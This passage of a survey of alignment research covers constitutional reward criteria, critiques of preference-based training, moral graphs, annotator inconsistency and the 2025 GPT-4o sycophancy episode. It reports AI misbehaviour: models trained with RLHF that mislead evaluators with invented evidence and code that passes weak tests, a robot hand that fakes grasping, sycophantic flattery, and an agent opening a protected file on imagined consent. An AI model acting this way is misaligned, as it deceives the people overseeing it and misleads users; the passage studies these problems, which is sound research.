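
The finished list has 329 criteria. The researchers used the 89 that varied enough in their tests or that they wanted to adjust. Even with this shorter list, Google's Gemma, one of the three models they studied, produced about 2.35 million separate scores. The argument from cost is hard to dispute at that volume, since no developer would pay people to do that much scoring.

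An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores. Suppose only two criteria matter for the question about the brother's loan: engagement with the user's goals, with a weight of 0.8, and excessive harshness, with a weight of −0.3. The blunt answer scores 3 for engagement and 2 for harshness, so its reward is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. The patient answer scores 2 for engagement and 0 for harshness, so its reward is 1.6 and the blunt answer wins. If the developer changes the weight on harshness to −0.5, the blunt answer's reward falls to 1.4 and the patient answer wins, even though the judge's scores haven't changed.

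The constitution does not contain these weights, so the researchers estimated them. They gave a model the entire constitution and a set of candidate answers and asked it to pick the best answer. They removed that answer, asked again, and repeated this until they had a full ranking. Then they found the weights that best predicted the rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options.

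They could then change a weight by hand, pick the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and fine-tune a model on those answers. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, all three models became more conservative, even on topics left out of the training. When they raised the weights on helpfulness, the models became more helpful but also more harmful. A constitution can include both helpfulness and safety, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

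Separate criteria also limited what the reward could learn from bad labels. The researchers altered comparisons of job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models they trained, while rewards built from the criteria passed on very little. The criterion for discrimination measures only whether a person's gender changes the recommendation, so no weight on it can make the reward favour sending women to one job and men to another.

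These results are encouraging for the view that written principles make training easier to inspect and correct. But Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned on the best of a fixed set of answers and did not use reinforcement learning, which pushes a model much harder toward high scores. They warn that a model under that pressure might exploit errors in the scoring or drift in ways that no criterion covers.

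### Who decides what "harmful" means

Coyne sees two kinds of influence in Constitutional AI. The developers choose the principles, and the judge extends the developers' judgement to new cases. But a principle against harmful answers doesn't define "harmful", so the judge relies on a sense of the word it learned in pretraining from an enormous number of people's writing. Coyne treats this second influence as a source of evidence, or perhaps of authority, depending on whether the judge draws on something like independent moral thought, community standards or a mixture of the two. He notes that combining extension with evidence or authority is often incoherent in ordinary RLHF.

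The mixture can be coherent if the developer wants it. Coyne allows that designers may prefer to follow an outside standard, such as the community's idea of harm. A developer that uses "harmful" in its ordinary sense can reasonably let an AI judge that has learned ordinary usage interpret the word. The developer would then need some evidence that the judge's usage is ordinary, because pretrained models carry values of their own.

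Coyne describes the principles as fairly specific, and so as a real expression of the developers' preferences. Some are specific, such as the one against preachy answers, but others are very vague. One of the 16 is simply to choose the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless", which is nearly the same instruction that InstructGPT's annotators received. In the 2022 experiment, a single model applied this principle to roughly 11,000 comparisons. Its labels would probably agree with one another better than forty people's would, but that agreement isn't evidence that the developers would have read the principle the same way. The argument from consistency is therefore weaker than it looks when the principles are vague.

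The rankings that Gaebler and colleagues collected suggest how much the choice of judge can matter. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, and all three models received its full text. Yet the weight on sycophancy that best fitted each model's rankings was positive for Gemma, near zero for Alibaba's Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. These differences may not come only from how the models interpreted the text, because each model also scored the answers it ranked, and a weight estimated alongside 88 others can reflect some overlapping trait. Still, a developer that chose Gemma as its judge would have trained its model towards sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it.

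A supporter of written principles can point out that the researchers caught the problem because the weight was visible. When they penalised sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The researchers also tried a more general safeguard that ruled out negative weights for good behaviours and positive weights for bad ones. Under that rule, the people who write the criteria decide whether each one counts for or against a response, and the judge's rankings affect only how much. That still leaves a lot to the judge, since the result in the loan example depended on a change in weight from −0.3 to −0.5.

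### Disagreement and a fixed text

When 100 annotators compare answers about the loan, the developer has a record of the 70 to 30 split, even if training later discards it. When an AI judge applies a list of principles instead, the training data won't show whether 30% of the public would reject its verdict. Critics can fairly say that this method skips over human disagreement. The 2022 principles are especially easy to criticize because Anthropic's researchers admit they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way.

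The reply is that people can settle their disagreements when they write the principles. The same researchers recommended that a wider group redevelop the principles and adapt them to the places where people would use the model. Collective Constitutional AI later drew its principles from public votes, and Coyne thinks the judge in such a system extends the judgement of the public body rather than that of the developers. Similarly, legislators argue over a statute once, and courts then apply it many times. A written principle is also easier to debate than a hundred thousand preference ratings.

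The strength of this reply depends on how the principles are worded. Two people who disagree about the brother could both vote for a principle that favours what a wise and ethical person would say, each confident that such a person would take their side. The vote would show a consensus, but the AI judge would then settle their dispute without them. A criterion about excessive harshness makes more of the dispute explicit. But the outcome may still depend on the criterion's weight, and few voters could say whether they prefer −0.3 or −0.5.

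Starting from cases might work better. Coyne mentions Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model extracts principles from comparisons that people have already made. People could then see what their choices imply before they endorse it. A developer could also show people the judge's verdicts on contested prompts and revise the principles wherever many of them object. Either approach would require annotators again, though for far fewer comparisons, and the developer would still have to decide what to do when half of them object.

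## The case that preferences are the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong training target, even if a developer could measure them perfectly and combine them fairly. They want an assistant to meet standards that suit its role, and they treat people's preferences as evidence about those standards.

They call the view they oppose preferentist and divide it into four theses:

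- People act, with some errors, to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility (the average utility of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by probability), and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
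- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

These views are related but distinct, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

### Values without a common scale

Critics argue that a utility function cannot represent what people care about, because preferences come from values and reasons, which a comparison leaves out. Suppose an annotator compares two replies to someone whose brother hasn't repaid a loan, and prefers the one that advises patience. She may care about family peace, or she may think the brother is too poor to pay. Her click is the same in both cases, but only the first reason would support patience with a rich brother.

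Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and still not regard them as equal. If they were exactly equal, an extra £100 for moving would be enough to make her move, but for many people it wouldn't be.

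A reward model can't represent a person who is unable to rank two answers even after one is slightly improved. It can only score one answer above, below or level with another, and if two answers are level, any improvement to one gives it the higher score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences. But they accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people willingly trade time against comfort. The argument therefore counts mostly against using one score for hard personal and political choices.

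### Rationality without a utility function

A preferentist could reply that a rational person would find some way to rank the options, because people who can't rank their options can be exploited. Suppose she can't compare a job in Lisbon with a job in Oslo. She gives up the Lisbon job for the Oslo one, then gives that up for the same Lisbon job at slightly lower pay, which she also can't compare with Oslo. She is now worse off than when she started.

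Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without ranking Lisbon against Oslo. They also object that expected utility theory only tells people how to pursue their preferences consistently. A consistently cruel person could meet its requirements.

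This matters more for theories about how advanced AI agents must behave than for ordinary RLHF. A developer can train on a score because it works, without believing that every rational agent has one.

### Satisfying one person, or everyone

The claim that an assistant should satisfy one user's preferences is harder to defend when those preferences change. Learning changes them, but so do addiction, social pressure and getting used to bad conditions. Gârbacea warns that the system itself can also change them.

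One remedy is to satisfy the preferences a user would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because some changes in preference don't correct a mistake. If a user converts to a religion, more information may not settle whether the assistant should serve her old preferences or her new ones.

The claim about many people rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences meet the axioms of expected utility theory, everyone shares the same beliefs, and the system's preferences also meet the axioms. If the system always follows unanimous preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people's preferences meet the axioms, because people can't always rank two options. Setting the weights also requires comparisons between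 people, and the theory doesn't supply the moral justification those comparisons need.

They add that developers can ask the wrong survey question. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, most may say yes. The total measures users' enjoyment but leaves out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto.

### An assistant with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the last two theses with norms for each system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what users want, leaves hard choices to them, respects their values even when those values conflict with an immediate request, and considers other people.

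These norms would get their authority from agreement among the people affected, an approach known as contractualism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards for a particular kind of system more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They also see little loss in letting different groups run different systems when those systems affect few people besides their users.

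Suppose a frightened patient with throat cancer writes to a medical AI assistant. Surgery offers the better chance of survival but would take her voice, while radiotherapy would probably spare it. She begs the assistant to tell her that radiotherapy will be fine. An assistant that maximises her immediate approval would say so. A more sophisticated one would predict how she would weigh survival against her voice if she were calm and informed, then steer her towards the treatment that prediction favours.

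A role-based assistant would respond to her fear first and make no promise it couldn't support. It would explain the risks and help her prepare questions for her doctors. The choice between survival and her voice would remain hers, and the assistant wouldn't claim to know which is better.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Annotators told to put truthfulness first would probably reject false reassurance too, so ordinary RLHF could also train a model not to offer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that annotators already judge whether answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, and that developers are wrong to describe those judgements as users' preferences. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call the labels, which makes their proposal easier to adopt but less radical than it first appears.

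### Linking values in a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a way to collect norms for a role from the public. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are more than a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, which is a practical matter, but her wish for a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects something she values.

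The process has five steps:

1. A participant chooses a contentious question that someone might ask a chatbot.
2. GPT-4 interviews her about what the chatbot should consider and about choices she has made herself, then writes a card listing what she pays attention to.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's, and other participants say whether that person became wiser.
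4. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that context.
5. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, finds the leading values in each context. A value gains more from being judged wiser than a highly ranked value than from beating an obscure one.

In the loan example, one participant might look for signs that silence is turning into resentment, and another for chances to let the brother raise the debt himself. Both might agree that it is wiser to look for a way to mention the debt that preserves his dignity, an answer that a vote between bluntness and patience would not have produced.

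Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who refused to do his homework, and the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

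The researchers then showed each participant their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. This is a good result for such divisive questions, but it doesn't show that participants approved of the whole graph. The method also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than two Polis exercises the researchers ran for comparison, though participants may have just preferred a personal interview to voting on short statements.

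The researchers also hoped that people with relevant experience would influence the result without anyone appointing them as experts. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, informed autonomy, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

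The stories may partly explain why people agreed on which values are wiser. The researchers had GPT-4 write each story to make a change in values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would be to tell each story in both directions. The researchers found only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to their starting point, but the graph had just 100 arrows across the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values, which left little opportunity for cycles. The study measured what people thought of the graph but did not test how a model trained on it would behave.

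### Thick models of value

The moral graph's designers later joined Zhi-Xuan and others to turn the idea into a wider research programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate, but not which ones people should hold. The paper compares this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say.

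Edelman and colleagues also find written principles too vague. If a model's principles tell it to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could supply them so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. This is a fair complaint about short lists of principles, but a text can also include definitions, priorities and examples. The 329 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues derived from Claude's constitution already have some of the structure that Edelman and colleagues want.

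The "full stack" in the title includes companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. A user wants meaningful connection, a platform records her engagement, its managers report daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each measure captures less of what she wanted, so aligning the model alone wouldn't help her much. Edelman and colleagues imagine intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of users and pay AI companies according to how much those users' lives improved. They concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

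### Approximating an agreement

An assistant guided by contractualism can't convene everyone affected each time it acts. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that the assistant instead approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. In a routine case it can follow an existing rule. In a harder one it can ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation between the people affected, though some decisions still need real people to negotiate.

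The ideal agreement can be defined as the one that maximizes the product of each person's gains. Suppose one arrangement gives two neighbours gains of 7 and 1, and another gives them 3 each. The second is better by this definition because its product is larger (9 against 7), even though its total is smaller (6 against 8). The assistant also subtracts a penalty for the effort of working out the answer. Suppose a rule leads to an arrangement worth 6 with a penalty of 1, and a simulated negotiation leads to one worth 9. The assistant should simulate the negotiation if the penalty for doing so is 2, but follow the rule if it is 5.

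Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did poorly on these cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first fell in between on both accuracy and length.

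The test shows that prompts can change how models reason about such cases, and that models can save effort on easy ones. It doesn't show that simulated negotiation finds what people would really accept, because the researchers wrote the correct answers using the ideal negotiation as their standard. An agent that opens the file is also relying on consent it has imagined, and if it is wrong, the owner finds out only afterwards.

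### Do comparisons come back?

A defender of preference training can reply that these alternatives still depend on comparisons. Someone has to judge whether an answer to the frightened patient respected her autonomy, and the obvious method is to show an annotator two answers and ask which respected it more. The arrows in the moral graph are majority votes on pairs. To train a model on the graph, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest having annotators or an AI judge rate how well each answer fits the leading value. Levine and colleagues define people's gains in terms of preferences or welfare, although they allow for other measures.

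The defender is right about the method, because training on norms still requires labels, a way to combine them and usually a score. Annotators can still split 70 to 30 over whether an answer respected the patient's autonomy or abandoned her.

Using comparisons as evidence doesn't make preferences the target, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly keep them as evidence. What counts as an annotator's mistake depends partly on the question asked. An annotator may find a reassuring answer to a patient more pleasant and still report that it misled the patient, much as Sparrow's annotators could apply rules they disliked.

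The defender can also keep preferences as the target but exclude choices made under addiction or correct for bias. Edelman and colleagues answer that deciding what counts as addiction, bias or full information requires norms from outside the theory. That is a good argument against relying on preferences alone, but preferences are still needed, because a norm meant to benefit the patient has little authority over her if she would still reject it when calm and well informed.

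### The risk of paternalism

Suppose the patient tells the assistant that she doesn't want to hear her chances of survival. An assistant committed to informed consent might override her choice and tell her anyway, for her own good. That would be paternalism, and defenders of preferences can fairly say that their approach at least starts from what people ask for.

On the choice of treatment, this objection is stronger against the sophisticated preference-maximiser, which would steer her towards what it predicts she would want, than against the role-based assistant, which leaves the decision to her. The objection is also weak against norms that protect other people, since an assistant that refuses to help a user threaten his brother isn't refusing for the user's benefit.

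The objection is much stronger when an assistant infers a patient's deeper values and ranks them above what she has just said. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow values to take priority over immediate requests, so an assistant that decides she values facing the truth could use that to justify ignoring her request. Edelman and colleagues want users to be able to inspect and contest the values a system attributes to them, which would help. But they say it is still an open problem to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think through a moral choice or subtly manipulating her. Until researchers can tell the difference, an assistant should normally follow a patient's explicit request about what she wants to hear.

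Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reduce the risk by letting the people affected negotiate the norms. Patients might agree, for example, that an assistant should ask how much they want to know before it gives figures. But when real agreement is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would settle for norms that people would hypothetically accept. Hypothetical acceptance would give patients no authority, in Coyne's sense, over the developer.

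## Do annotators' comparisons report real preferences?

Developers may treat annotators' judgments as votes, as evidence or as applications of a written standard, but each use requires the judgments to be meaningful. RLHF assumes that an annotator who picks one response over another is reporting a preference she holds. Survey researchers and psychologists have doubted similar assumptions since the 1960s. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends those doubts to training data and argues that developers should find out whether their labels reflect preferences before debating how to combine them.

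### Three ways to answer without reporting a preference

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a study published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers predicted the later ones so poorly that many people might as well have answered at random. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change sharply when "I don't know" is an option. An annotation form with no middle option, like Anthropic's early one, gives an annotator no way to report that she has no preference.

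The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people form many of their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why people choose one option but rate the other higher, or why they react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. An annotator who has just read about a family feud might favour a response that advises patience with a brother who owes money, but favour a blunter one after reading about people who never repay their debts. Both answers reflect things she cares about, but the developer can't predict from either what she would say next week.

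Annotators can answer different questions without knowing it. One reads "helpful" as informative, another as comforting, and a third as practical. Each would give the same answer again next month, so repeating the question would not expose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues think the developer should then improve the question instead of personalising the model. But different readings are harder to separate from different preferences than they suggest, since someone who reads "helpful" as comforting may be telling the developer what she wants from an assistant.

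Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is plainly better. They expect this to be less common when questions are ambiguous, unfamiliar or about values.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

Most preference datasets can't show how often annotators change their minds, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow a rough check. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

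Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. The prompts in a pair had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include differences that are not contradictions. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. Some of the other replies may have differed only slightly, but a person who gives different scores to different replies is doing what the task requires.

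In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two, so similar prompts could differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts differed in harm in four of the seven pairs. In one of those pairs, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. By the definitions in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the direction they expected.

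Their stricter count is more informative. In 47 cases, someone gave scores more than 30 points apart to prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, and in 31 cases, someone rated the milder prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. These 78 cases make up 11.6% of the 673. In one of them, a person gave 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

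Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her similar pairs, compared with a pooled rate of 20%. Both rates can be correct, because annotators with more pairs count for more in the pooled rate. If one person contradicts herself on 10 of 100 pairs and two others do so on one of two, the pooled rate is 12% and the median person's rate is 50%. But an appendix table that uses the same threshold of 0.9 lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain why its main count has only 683.

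The 56% and the reported average gap of 23.7 points may both come from the larger count. If only 136 of 683 pairs had gaps of 15 points or more, those 136 would have to average at least 59 points to produce that average, even if every other gap were just under 15. The claim that a typical annotator contradicts herself more than half the time is unreliable until someone reconciles the two counts.

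### "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100

The cleanest cases are 44 in which the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers considered what each exchange was about, how good the reply was, how the scores differed, whether there were several conflicting ways to judge it, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They then classified the cases:

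| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion built on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Error in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 |

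We can't tell from these cases how common such swings are, because the researchers left out everyone who gave the same reply similar scores. There are also few cases, and three of the pairs come from the three scores for "Hello".

The researchers classified a case as "no opinion" largely when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But a person might give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and later give it 50 because nothing about it is impressive. She would be using the scale inconsistently, which is a problem for the developer, but a different one from having no opinion.

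All 25 cases of "no opinion" involved plain facts or small talk, such as greetings and thanks. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those four as "no opinion". The cases therefore provide little evidence that annotators lack opinions on moral and political questions, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most.

Swings in scores also may not carry over to comparisons. Suppose an annotator scores two answers 87 and 70 on Monday, then 54 and 40 on Friday. She has become much stricter but still prefers the first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two answers is sometimes more direct than answering the survey questions Converse studied. Nobody can tell from these scores how often annotators would reverse a comparison.

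In the most dramatic example from PluriHarms, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by changing boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. PluriHarms treats the two requests as equivalent, but the first averaged 80 and the second 65, so many people seem to have seen a difference. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws are better evidence of inconsistent scoring. Their averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of people gave them scores more than 30 points apart.

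### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases harm labels downward. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variation in the annotator's ratings within that theme by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

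This measure never compares two ratings of the same prompt. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. One person rates all five at 90, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first appears perfectly consistent and averages 90. The second averages 50 and would usually appear much less consistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully. The 13-point difference could therefore arise even if nobody changed her mind.

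The paper's best-known result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that drew panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different label from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

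Even 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels would flip if the researchers removed a random half of the annotators. Li and colleagues aimed to have 64% of their prompts near the middle of the harm scale, where small changes in who rates a prompt can easily flip its label. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

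Their advice doesn't depend on these disputed figures. They recommend that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If a project pays for 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 bill. The developer would then know how often its own annotators reverse themselves, which it can't learn from the published figures.

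### When wavering carries information

Defenders of standard RLHF can reply that the method does not require annotators to be perfectly consistent. If an annotator picks answer A 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model represents this as a modest preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat an opinion that varies with which legitimate considerations come to mind.

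Random answers may do little harm either. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators firmly prefer blunt advice about the loan, and the other 60 have no opinion and click at random. Bluntness wins by 40 + 30 = 70 votes to 30, as before, and the language model learns to give the answer that everyone with an opinion prefers. But the random votes would mislead a developer who wants to represent minorities. Pairwise calibration, for example, would give 30% of the weight to reward functions that favour patience, although nobody in this group prefers it.

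Choices made by annotators who have no opinion do more damage when they lean one way. Suppose 20 annotators firmly prefer a blunt answer to a patient one, and another 80 have no opinion but pick the longer answer 70% of the time. If the patient answer is longer, the blunt one gets 20 + 24 = 44 votes and loses. More labels of the same kind would only give the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong result.

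A richer model of noise can correct for this if the developer has collected the right data. Showing the answers in random order cancels out a habit of picking the first one. With enough comparisons, the developer can estimate how much length affects people's choices and subtract that effect, but it must then decide whether some people have good reason to prefer longer answers. By repeating questions, the developer can learn which annotators waver and on which topics. But it can't distinguish an annotator who is evenly torn from one who doesn't care, because both pick each answer half the time. Telling them apart requires an "unsure" option or an interview. A noise model also won't fix a disagreement about what "helpful" means, because annotators who disagree about that still answer consistently.

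The PluriHarms ratings are clearly not all noise. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the harm level Li and colleagues had intended for each prompt. AI safety models also predicted individuals' ratings better when tailored to each person. This would not happen if people rated at random, although some of the improvement may come from learning that one person gives higher scores than another.

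### Stable approval of wrong answers

Annotators can also clearly prefer correct answers yet consistently approve wrong ones. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only two-dimensional images, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

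Text can mislead annotators in less obvious ways. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. They also trained language models of about seven billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Participants earned more when they judged correctly.

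After RLHF, people approved the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, approval rose sharply:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
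| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the model's faulty programs often passed those tests. Participants spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier models' answers, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

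A more recent check has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original claims, but they did not rerun the others. They do not dispute that training on people's approval can reward misleading answers.

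The bugs matter less for the experiment's findings about the people judging the answers. Before any RLHF, they approved 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers in the table and 30% of the wrong programs. Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and experts with more time would presumably do better. Still, these error rates suggest that a developer shouldn't treat hurried approval as evidence that an answer is correct. Asking the same people again wouldn't necessarily help, because they could make the same mistake twice. The developer needs to include some questions with known answers, or give people the time and tools to check.

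### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Flattery is harder to study this way because there is no correct answer to check it against. A user who enjoys praise sincerely approves of it, even if it is bad for her. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that RLHF could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that nobody knew how much of it RLHF caused. In 2025, OpenAI provided an example from a product with 500 million weekly users.

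OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed the model's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

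User approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company made several changes at once and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so nobody outside it can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up button. The account is stronger evidence that user approval failed as a test, since OpenAI checked it before the release and the results wrongly favored going ahead.

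The case also does not show that ordinary annotators reward flattery to the same degree, since they are not rating advice about their own lives. OpenAI said its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy, but it did not say how much that signal depended on annotators.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but not flattery they still enjoy. In its second, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It would then rely on its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and its staff's judgement to overrule what users say they like.

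## Whose values do trained reward models carry?

A reward model may score the blunt answer about the brother's loan above the patient one for any of three reasons. The annotators may have preferred bluntness. The developer may have told them to reward directness, or shown them only blunt answers. Or the base model may have leaned towards bluntness before it was trained on any comparisons. A developer who wants a different score needs to know which reason applies, because hiring different annotators may do little about the second or third.

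### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

Most preference datasets record almost nothing about the people who made the comparisons. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They matched two samples to census data for Britain and the United States and spread the rest across the world's regions. The participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

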